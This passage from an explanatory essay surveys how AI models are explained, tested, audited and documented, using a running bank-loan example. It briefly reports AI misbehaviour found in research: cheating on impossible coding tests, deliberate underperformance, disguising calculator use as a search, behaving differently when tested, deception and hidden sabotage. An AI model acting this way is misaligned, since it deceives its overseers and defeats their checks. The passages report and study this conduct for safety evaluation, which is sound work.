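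Sometimes a tool revealed useful evidence that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These results don't show that developers can ignore a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which testers who saw only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They add that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Still, a developer who wants to know what a model does should probably start with a large and varied set of prompts. *Would this change your answer?* tests three such tools in another way, by checking whether they help an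 observer predict how a change to the input will affect a model's answer.

### How much the tools cover, and for whom

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The natural-language autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained and examine only one layer. Explaining 70% of the variance also doesn't mean that 70% of the statements are true, or that they cover 70% of the reasons for an output.

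A graph that passes its tests may not be the only correct one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers who find a circuit (a set of connected parts that produces a behaviour) often write as if it were the only one. Other circuits can usually produce the same behaviour. A bank that finds a path from the missed payment to the refusal can say the missed payment contributed, but not that it was the whole reason.

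Few loan applicants could use an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their interface takes some time to learn, and the simple diagrams in their paper took much selection and grouping by hand. Natural-language autoencoders are more accessible, and Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try them on a public website. But a reader who doesn't know the method can't easily tell accurate descriptions from invented ones. Anthropic's announcement advertised the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* warns that a regulator who believes this may treat a description as testimony, or the lack of one as proof that nothing is wrong.

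For now, these tools are best suited to developers, who can test a finding and then explain the tested part in their own words. For example, a lay reader can understand "The model represented a possible rhyme before writing the line" without seeing any features.

### Full understanding or useful parts

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of how models work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that they should, partly because understanding a model's mechanism makes it much easier to find out what the model is actually doing. It cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the safety argument that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures or deception, but acknowledges that the work takes substantial resources.

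Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope to fully reverse-engineer models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he now recommends working on specific safety problems and measuring progress with tasks that have a clear result. He cites work by Anthropic in which adding a pattern to a model's activations was more effective than complex methods at dealing with the model's awareness that it was being tested. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda hoped to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and use other techniques to fill the gaps.

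A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that this approach makes researchers do the extra work of reading internals and then compete with methods that skip it. Work survives if it wins the comparison, even if it produces no understanding. AuditBench is such a comparison, and prompts performed best on it. Nanda's side can reply that a developer who needs to find a hidden behaviour should use whatever method finds it.

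*Understanding AI from the Inside* presents models built to be easier to read as a possible compromise. One example is the language model described earlier, which has a layer of labelled concepts. Developers of such models would do less reverse-engineering afterwards, but they would have to accept limits on how they build them.

How much of a model a developer needs to understand depends on what it wants to claim about a decision. If the bank finds a feature for the applicant's postcode and shows that suppressing it changes the decision, it has good evidence that the model used her postcode, even if it understands nothing else about the model. But if the bank wants to assure her that the postcode played no part, failing to find such a feature isn't enough, because the postcode could have affected the decision through computation that the bank's tools don't cover.

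## Testing and documenting behaviour instead of explaining it

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and nobody is certain why it works. They use both drugs because they have evidence of what they do. Some philosophers think the same kind of evidence is enough for algorithms. On this view, a developer should test a model thoroughly on the task it will perform and publish the results, but doesn't have to explain how the model reaches its conclusions.

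### The argument from medicine

A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Preferring models that people can follow may also harm patients if those models miss more cases of a disease.

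In the pneumonia case, a model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Supporters of testing reply that the model was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home, a use nobody had tested. Developers could state which uses of a model they have tested, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

Testing is harder than this answer suggests. An ordinary accuracy test on the hospitals' records would have shown nothing wrong. A trial that sent patients home on the model's advice might have revealed the danger, but only by putting them at risk. The researchers noticed the danger because one of their models consisted of rules they could read.

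Test results are also a poor answer to someone who asks about her own case. The refused applicant can't do anything with the fact that only 6% of the people the bank approves fail to repay. But if the bank tells her that a missed payment counted against her, she can check the record and may find that the payment was someone else's. Patients can often find out whether a drug works for them, but she will never get the chance to show that she would have repaid. Most people would probably agree that the bank owes her a reason for the refusal, which an error rate doesn't provide.

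Other people may need test results more than reasons. An auditor who suspects that a bank refuses women more often than men with the same records can compare the decisions directly. A developer who wants to know beforehand what a model will do has to run it, even if explanations are available.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts the misbehaviour of a new language model:

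1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated search to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind, give a language model fixed instructions for recognising it, and count how many replies it flags. This rate is the forecast.
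5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports tests of this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across the releases, they compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual test 7 times. The method's median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7.

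A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer to the actual rate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but were no better on average. They were more useful for the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for 8 of them.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They think the forecast was wrong mainly because the replay did not reproduce the real conditions accurately. They estimate that a perfect reproduction would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

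Models are also less likely to recognise replays as tests. They often recognise ordinary tests and may behave differently in them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify which conversations were tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those in every conventional test set.

Outside auditors can't see a company's private conversations, so the researchers also tried 100,000 public ones from the WildChat collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results may still be accurate enough to show which problems are common.

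A bank replacing its loan model could use the same idea by running last year's applications through the new model and counting the decisions that change. This would miss problems in how the new model treats applicants unlike last year's.

### Estimating and forecasting rare outputs

The loan formula always gives the same applicant the same score, but a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question safely a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. OpenAI says that replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. But a model that receives a million questions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will produce about one harmful answer a day.

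*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when asked each one 10,000 times.

Generating that many answers is expensive, so the researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its activations. They collect answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

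estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the probability that the real model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each time the unsafe version gives that answer, it counts as only 1/1,000, because the real model is a thousand times less likely to give it. In 500 attempts the unsafe version should give it about 50 times, and 50/1,000 divided by 500 is 1 in 10,000, which is the real model's rate.

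The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a developer can't assume that an estimate for one wording applies to another.

Several newer methods try to estimate the probability of rarer events or avoid the need for an unsafe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and focus more on half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities as low as one in a billion and proposes a better way to score such estimates. Developers also want to read examples of rare failures, but these remain hard to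 get. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that no earlier training method beat simply sampling until some examples turn up and then training the model on them.

All of this concerns known questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst question will be when a model receives far more questions than the developer tested. They measure the probability that each test question produces the unwanted output, and extend the trend among the riskiest ten:

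−ln(−ln pₙ) = c + d × ln n

where pₙ is the probability for the riskiest of n questions, and c and d come from fitting a straight line. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces the output about once in 3,000 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it 1.8% of the time. If the line continues, the figure will be 13.5% for 10,000 questions and 37% for 100,000. A test with a few hundred questions would probably have given no warning.

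The researchers tested this forecasting method with questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that future questions will resemble those in the test. That assumption would fail if people adapted their questions to get around a model's safeguards, which the researchers did not test.

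### Automated auditors

Developers can also have a language model invent the test situations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to look for. An auditor model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing its users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic says testing an idea this way takes a person only minutes.

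In the first trial, Petri tested 14 leading models with 111 instructions and provoked deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has since used it on every new Claude model, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the conversations more realistic, because models can recognise tests.

The results show what a model can do under pressure, but developers shouldn't read them as forecasts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs.

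In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. The sample was small, though, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. In AuditBench, where the models had learned not to confess, the agent often failed even with the best tool.

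### Predicting success from a task's demands

A benchmark score is an average, so it is of little use for predicting how a model will do on the next task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that figure would give the model the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest.

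The ADeLe method rates tasks on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other sources of difficulty, such as a task's length. A language model assigns the ratings by following written descriptions of each level. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble after someone moves it while she is away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

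The developer runs a model on 16,108 questions rated on several scales and finds the level on each scale at which the model starts to fail. Suppose a model's abilities on four of the scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2. For better predictions, the developer can train a small program on the ratings and the model's past results.

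Zhou and colleagues tried this with 15 language models, and their predictions for individual questions were better than those of programs that worked from the question's text, especially for new kinds of tasks.

A developer can turn a prediction from ADeLe into a plain explanation, such as "This task needs more logical reasoning than the model can reliably do". But ADeLe predicts whether an answer will be correct, not what it will be. It is of little use for loan decisions, because nobody knows at the time whether approving or refusing is correct.

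### Test suites with an expected change

A programmer can test a program without reading its code by writing down what it should do with certain inputs and checking that it does. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this practice to language models. Three of them had earlier developed LIME. Their method, CheckList, uses three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks simple cases with known answers.
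- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The developer lists the abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, and tries to write all three kinds of test for each one. Templates make this quicker. The developer replaces some words in a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" with gaps and lists the words that can go in each gap, and the software fills in all the combinations.

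The researchers used CheckList on commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a place name must not change the result | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding an insult must not make the result clearly more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" must not count as negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

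The third row covers many sentences of the same form. These programs date from 2019, and today's are surely better, but the method is still in use. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the method to large language models. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A test suite still covers only the cases its author thought of, which is one reason to also use an automated auditor.

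The bank could write three tests for its loan formula. Changing the applicant's name must not change the score, adding a missed payment must lower it, and lengthening the credit history must raise it. The formula passes the first two but fails the third for applicants without a stable income, whose scores stay the same. The developer can discover this without looking at the formula, but whether it is a fault depends on what the bank wanted.

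### What a specification explains

A behaviour specification is a document in which a developer states how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both cover, for example, what a model should do when a user asks for something that the business providing the service has prohibited.

A specification records what the developer intended. If a shop instructs its chatbot not to discuss a competitor's products, and the specification requires it to follow such instructions, the developer can tell a customer that the chatbot's refusal was intended. But the model might have refused for some reason other than the rule. If a model breaks a rule, the specification shows that the developer didn't intend this, but not why it happened.

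To measure how often a model departs from its specification, a developer writes situations in which a rule applies, collects the model's replies, has a person or another model judge them against the rule, and reports the share that break it. Replaying past conversations can show how often the model breaks the rule in normal use. These measurements are only as reliable as the judgments behind them. Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deception often depends on a readable chain of thought, which future models may not provide.

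The bank can test a rule for the loan formula on every possible applicant, because there are only eight. If the specification says that a long credit history should always raise the score, the bank has to change either the formula or that rule, because the formula failed the test above.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Developers record what they know about a model in several kinds of document. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, how they collected it, and what it leaves out. A model card is a short, standard document that states what a model is for, how its developer tested it, and where it fails. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) dates the first proposal for model cards to 2018 and notes that model makers now use them widely.

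A system card covers the whole product, because some risks come from the data, tools and safeguards around a model. *Blueprints of Trust* argues that companies building a model into their own systems need this wider information. AI laboratories use the term "system card" for the much longer reports they publish with new models, which include many safety test results. Williams and colleagues suggest that these reports should also forecast misbehaviour, and that the developer should later compare the forecasts with the real rates. Readers could then see how far to trust the next forecasts.

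Many published model cards leave out what an outsider would most want to know. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Over 90% described the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and the measures used to test it. Only about 60% listed uses the model was unsuitable for, and only about 20% included anything on interpretability.

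*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied machine-readable inventories of models on the same website and found the largest gaps in the information that should come from model cards. Models with a link to a research paper were better documented, with about 65% naming a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. Even among models with both a paper and a named dataset, only 49% stated any technical limitations.

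Test results are patchy too. In June 2026, the collection behind *Evaluation Cards* (2026) had 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results cover less than 3% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

Language models could write some of the missing documents, but they also leave gaps. In *MetaGAI* (2026), one model wrote cards with almost no invented information but omitted 21% of what they should have contained. Giving it more source material hardly helped. All the models did worse on cards for datasets, partly because research papers contain little about topics such as privacy and maintenance.

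### A model card for the loan example

Here is a card for the bank's loan model, with invented test results:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Decides whether to offer a small personal loan. The bank has not tested it for mortgages or for setting interest rates. |
| **Information used** | Whether the applicant has a stable income, has missed a payment and has a long credit history. |
| **Decisions** | Approves people with a stable income who have never missed a payment or have a long credit history. Refuses everyone else. |
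| **Test result** | Of 1,000 past borrowers whom the model would have approved, 60 did not repay. |
| **Known weaknesses** | A long credit history does not help people without a stable income. The bank does not know how many of the people it refuses would have repaid. |
| **If you disagree** | Ask a loan officer to check your three answers and review the decision. |

The refused applicant can learn from the third line what would have got her the loan. The fourth line is more useful to an auditor, who might also ask for separate figures for different groups of borrowers. The card can describe every decision in two sentences only because the model is so small. If the model had thirty features, the developer could still fill in the purpose, test result and weaknesses, but the third line would have to be an approximation. The applicant would then need a separate explanation of her own refusal.

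## Whether a short explanation can be true of a complex model

If the bank sums up its loan model in one condition, the most accurate summary is "We approve people with a stable income". This is right for seven of the eight possible applicants, but wrong for the applicant who asked, because the bank refused her even though she has a stable income.

| Summary | Right for | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|
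| Refuse everyone | 5 of 8 | The three kinds of people who get loans |
| Approve if the income is stable | 7 of 8 | The refused applicant |
| Approve if the income is stable and there is no missed payment | 7 of 8 | Her friend, who has all three features |
| Approve if the income is stable and there is either no missed payment or a long history | 8 of 8 | Nobody |

The second condition moves the error from the applicant to her friend without making the summary more accurate. A developer who compared the two summaries by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer either. A summary can also be accurate overall and still serve the people who receive it badly. If only 2% of applicants gave the same three answers as she did, the one-condition summary would be right 98% of the time, but it would be wrong about everyone with a stable income whom the bank refused.

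In this case the bank can fix the problem by adding a few words, because the exact rule fits in one sentence. A larger model's exact rule may be too long for that.

### Counting the possible rules

With n yes/no features, there are 2ⁿ possible applicants. A decision rule gives each of them a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. Three features allow 256 rules. With twenty features, there are 1,048,576 possible applicants, and the number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits.

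An exact description has to single out one rule from all the others, and there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. Most rules on 20 features therefore need about a million bits to describe. At 8 bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters holds 24,000 bits, so a typical rule would fill about 44 pages. With 30 features, it would fill about 45,000 pages. These figures are underestimates, because they assume that every string of characters can stand for a rule, while most strings are not sentences.

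Even an approximate description of a typical rule has to be long. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that, for a rule chosen at random, almost certainly every explanation below a certain length is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. The paper puts that length at nearly 2ⁿ bits for n features, but the proof supports only about 0.18 × 2ⁿ, which is still almost eight pages for 20 features.

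However, a model that does well on new applicants must have picked up some regularity, and a description can use the same regularity to save space. A typical rule is as irregular as a million coin flips. Knowing its decisions on half the applicants would not help anyone guess the next one, so no training procedure could learn it from past borrowers.

Real applicants also vary less than the count assumes. Suppose the 20 features come in ten pairs whose answers always agree, such as "has a mortgage" and "makes mortgage payments". Then only 1,024 kinds of applicant exist, and the decision for each one can be listed in 1,024 bits, which fit in 128 characters. Rao proves a more general version for numerical features. If a model takes 1,000 measurements but the real data lie close to a surface with 10 dimensions, the length of a good explanation grows with the number of dimensions rather than the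 number of measurements.

The regularity may not hold for combinations of answers that nobody has given, and an exact description would have to cover those too. So the count shows that developers can't promise a short, exact explanation for every model that training might produce, though a particular model may still have one.

### Kolmogorov complexity

To say anything about a particular model, researchers need a measure of how complicated it is. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "01" repeated a million times, which is two million characters long but can be printed with one line of code. For a list of two million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself.

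The complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output for every input, so it depends only on the model's behaviour. If a neural network with a billion weights makes the same loan decisions as a one-sentence rule for every possible applicant, the two are equally complex in this sense. The number of weights therefore sets only an upper limit on the network's complexity.

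The choice of programming language changes a model's measured complexity by no more than a fixed amount. A bigger difficulty is that no general method can calculate this complexity. If a developer finds a short program that behaves like the model, the model's complexity is low, but if she doesn't find one, a short program may still exist.

### Why a simpler explanation must differ somewhere

Rao's main argument has three premises:

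1. A model is a function that turns each input into an output.
2. An explanation is another such function, one simple enough for people to interpret, and its simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity.
3. If an explanation gave the same output as the model for every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the model, so the model could not be the more complex of the two.

An explanation less complex than the model therefore gives a different output for at least one input. The argument is sound, but its conclusion is close to true by definition, since a model's complexity is the length of its shortest exact description. The exact sentence about the loan model is consistent with this. It is shorter than the table of eight applicants, but both describe the same behaviour and so have the same complexity.

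Rao also proves that, beyond some length, each addition to an explanation of a smooth model reduces the error by no more than the one before. The theorem would hold even if the earlier improvements came in jumps, because once an explanation is exact, further additions can't reduce the error at all. The loan summaries improve in jumps, with the first condition removing two errors, the second none and the third the last one.

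An explanation that has to hold only near one input can be much simpler than a global one, and it never needs to be more complex, because the global one would also work there. If the score changes slowly around an applicant, a single number such as "about 40 points" may be close enough for everyone who resembles her, however complicated the model is elsewhere. Rao claims that wider neighbourhoods need hardly any more space, but this part of the proof has a gap. It relies on a program that looks up the right value for each part of the neighbourhood, and it leaves out the bits needed to store those values. The local explanation is certain to be simpler only where one value fits the whole neighbourhood.

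For the refused applicant, the bank could say, "Anyone with a missed payment needs both a stable income and a long credit history." This is exactly right for all four possible applicants with a missed payment. The words "with a missed payment" matter because people often assume that an explanation of one case also applies to cases they see as similar, as Subhash and colleagues point out.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

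Suzuki and Wang bring in how well the model performs. They prove that the following four conditions can't all hold at once:

- The environment is complex, meaning that the right outputs are hard to produce from the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

This theorem covers any written explanation, whereas the theorem about attribution covered one family of methods. For an explanation to be completely faithful, Suzuki and Wang require that a fixed program, standing in for the reader, can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output to any desired precision. They leave interpretability undefined, assuming only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and then show that a short explanation can't meet the other conditions.

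For an input x, its right output y and a completely faithful explanation e of what the model does with x, they prove that

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives the right output. Its negative logarithm, the surprisal, is 1 bit for a probability of a half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the maximum number of bits per character. The third term is a small correction, about 29 bits for a page. C(y | x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output given the input, which is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. The constant c is the same for every model, input and output.

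Ignoring the correction and the constant, the length of the explanation plus the model's surprisal at the right output is at least the complexity of that output. So if the output is complex and the surprisal is low, the explanation must be long.

Someone with a completely faithful explanation can work out the probability the model gives to every output. They can then assign short code names to likely outputs and longer ones to unlikely outputs, so that each name takes about as many bits as the output's surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability). The explanation and the code name together are enough to produce the output, so their combined length can't be shorter than the shortest instructions for producing it.

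A developer who publishes a model's code and weights has provided a completely faithful explanation, but nobody can read it. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading non-fiction at normal speed, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years to read at that rate. The world record for memorising the digits of pi amounts to 233,000 bits, less than a quarter of the number needed to describe a typical rule on 20 features.

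### How complex an output has to be

An ASCII character takes 7 bits, so a page of 3,000 characters holds 21,000 bits. Leaving c aside, the inequality rules out a one-page explanation only if the right output has a complexity of more than about 21,000 bits given the input. A yes/no loan decision has a complexity of about one bit, so the theorem never limits its explanation.

Suzuki and Wang's definition of complete faithfulness covers only whether an explanation reproduces the model's output, and ignores the reasons for that output. "The model refuses this applicant with probability 1" counts as a completely faithful explanation of the refusal because a reader can use it to calculate the probability of both possible outputs. Yet it is the same useless "no" that the bank's customer received at the start. Rao's definition has the same limitation.

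A single output from a model that writes text can be complex enough to make the limit on explanations tight, but length alone is not sufficient. If someone asks for a story, thousands of different stories would be acceptable, and even an excellent model gives each of them a tiny probability. The surprise at any particular story is then so large that it may satisfy the inequality by itself. The limit becomes tight when the right output is long, irregular and almost certain, as when someone asks for the exact wording of a ten-page contract that the model has memorized. A completely faithful explanation of that output has to contain the contract in some form. Suzuki and Wang use an extreme case of this kind, with one long and irregular right answer, to prove that surprise doesn't always make up for complexity.

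For models with yes/no outputs, such as loan models, the number of possible rules is the more relevant limit. This limit applies only to an exact explanation of the whole model.

### What each view gives up

The five views about what developers should do resolve the conflict in different ways:

| View | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Build an interpretable model | Good performance, if the environment is complex |
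| Explain a complex model's decisions one at a time | Complete faithfulness |
| Ask the model | Complete faithfulness |
| Read the model's internals | Interpretability for a full account, complete faithfulness for a partial one |
| Test and document behaviour | Complete faithfulness, since test results describe only some of the behaviour |

Supporters of interpretable models would object to the first row. In these terms, Rudin's position is that many environments are not complex, so a simple model can perform well without a trade-off, which is compatible with the theorem. For complex environments, Suzuki and Wang agree that developers can keep complete faithfulness by accepting a simpler model that performs worse.

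The theorem also applies to explanations of a model's internals. Suzuki and Wang point out that a developer can treat the numbers inside the model as part of its output, and the same inequality then limits an explanation of the internals and the output together. This matches a division among interpretability researchers, some of whom want a complete account, however long, while others settle for useful parts.

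Rao similarly concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once. They would have to limit how complex models may be, accept some error, or accept that people can't understand the models. But the proof shows only that a simple explanation of a very complex model differs from it on at least one input. It doesn't show that the error grows with the model's complexity. An explanation that was wrong about one applicant in a billion would satisfy Rao's theorem, and most regulators would probably call that error negligible.

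### Short explanations and what readers know

A short program can be hard to follow. A few lines of code will print the digits of pi, but nobody can read those lines and say what the millionth digit is. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how long a calculation takes. Their result still holds, because it depends only on the premise that an interpretable explanation is short. But some models with short exact descriptions may still have no explanation that a person can use.

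One could also question whether an explanation has to be short. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that people can follow a long text if it is regular, and reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent. A better objection is that people use long documents without reading all of them. A loan officer with a 44-page rulebook and a good index may need only one page for each applicant, though an auditor judging the whole rulebook would still need to read all of it.

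An explanation can also rely on what readers already know. It can say just "stable income" because the reader knows what jobs, wages and contracts are. A hospital can tell a doctor that its model uses the standard formula for body mass index without printing the formula. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, the constant c, which is negative, accounts for the reader's knowledge. The proof makes its magnitude at least three times the length of the program that represents the reader. If it took a million bits to write down what a doctor knows, the inequality would set no limit until the right output was more complex than three million bits.

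This knowledge helps only when the model's behaviour fits concepts the reader has. If a network has learned a pattern in chest X-rays that no radiologist has noticed, the developer has to describe it from scratch, and the description may be long. It is hard to say how often this happens.

### Explanations that are true but incomplete

Rao's theorem doesn't show where an explanation differs from the model, or how often, but the bank can check the cases that matter by running both on past applications. If they never disagree on 10,000 applications chosen at random, the bank can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000. It should also report the rate of disagreement separately for the people it refuses, since they are the ones who will ask for an explanation.

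The bank can also avoid false statements altogether by claiming less. Compare these two:

- "We approve people with a stable income."
- "We never approve people without a stable income."

The two sentences are about equally short. The first is wrong about the refused applicant, while the second is true of all eight applicants because it leaves open what happens to people who do have a stable income. Under Rao's and Suzuki and Wang's definitions, the second sentence isn't a complete explanation, because nobody could use it to work out every output. But it is completely true, and a sentence like it can be true of a model of any complexity. For instance, "the model is not given your postcode" can be true even of a model with a trillion weights, as long as the developer never includes the postcode in the input.

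A short explanation of a complex model therefore has to sacrifice either accuracy or coverage, and the developer can often choose which. An explanation that sacrifices coverage can still mislead. If the bank told the refused applicant only that it never lends to people without a stable income, she might conclude that it had doubts about hers. The bank has to pick the true statement that bears on her case, such as the one about people with a missed payment.

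The theorems are also about how long a statement is, and even a short one can be hard to check. The bank can test its sentence on every possible applicant, but no developer can test "this chatbot never gives dangerous advice" on every possible conversation.

Few people need a completely faithful explanation unless they want to rule out all hidden behaviour. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and writing AI rules that assume explanations will be incomplete. Rao suggests that regulators state, for each purpose, which inputs an explanation must cover, how much error they will tolerate and what kind of explanation they will accept. Rao also worries that the EU's AI Act may demand the impossible by requiring transparency from complex, accurate systems. But the Act, as Rao quotes it, requires "sufficient transparency", and an incomplete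 explanation could well be sufficient.

### Measuring how much detail a formula needs

The theorems don't establish how quickly explanations have to grow as models become more complex. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tried to measure this growth for formulas. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a dataset, and measured each formula's size by counting each number, variable and operation as one node. By this count, the loan formula would have 15 nodes.

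A language model then explained each formula in words, starting at the lowest of five levels of detail. Level 0 covers the overall trend, level 1 covers each term and the direction of its effect, and level 4 covers every term in full. A second copy of the model received only the explanation and tried to write down the formula. The researchers compared the two formulas on 200 inputs. If the results differed by more than 2% of the outcome's standard deviation on any input, the first model tried again at the next level.

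They did this 50 times on each of five datasets:

| Dataset | Nodes in the formula | Explanations that passed | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, best fitted by a product of two variables | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Artificial data from a polynomial | 7 | 88% | 2 |
| Medical data on diabetes | 9–13 | 80% | 1 |
| Artificial data from trigonometric functions | 5–17 | 90% | 1 |
| Artificial data with several kinds of effect | 12–17 | 62% | 2 |

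84% of the explanations passed at some level, most of them at level 1. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. The correlation probably leaves out the hardest cases, because failed explanations have no passing level. In four datasets, the level varied more between repeated explanations of the same formula than between formulas, although in two of those datasets the formula was always the same.

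This is weak evidence about length. The researchers recorded the level of detail they requested, not the number of words, and the explanations may not have kept to that level. Many of the explanations that passed at level 1 probably included more than the instructions called for, because nobody could recover a formula's exact numbers from the directions of its effects. The formulas were also tiny compared with most learned models, a single small language model played both roles, and no people read the explanations.

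An explanation can describe a model accurately even if the model describes the world poorly. Some formulas fitted the trigonometric data very badly, accounting for as little as 12% of the variation in the outcome, yet 90% of the explanations passed.

### What would settle the question

Part of the disagreement is about whether the environments in which people use large models are complex. Suzuki and Wang admit that nobody can calculate this, and treat it as a hypothesis. Their evidence is that programs could not write good text until large language models came along. If somebody wrote a short program that performed as well as a large language model, the hypothesis would be false and the four conditions would no longer conflict. Every interpretable model that matches a black box is a similar result on a smaller scale, limited to its own task.

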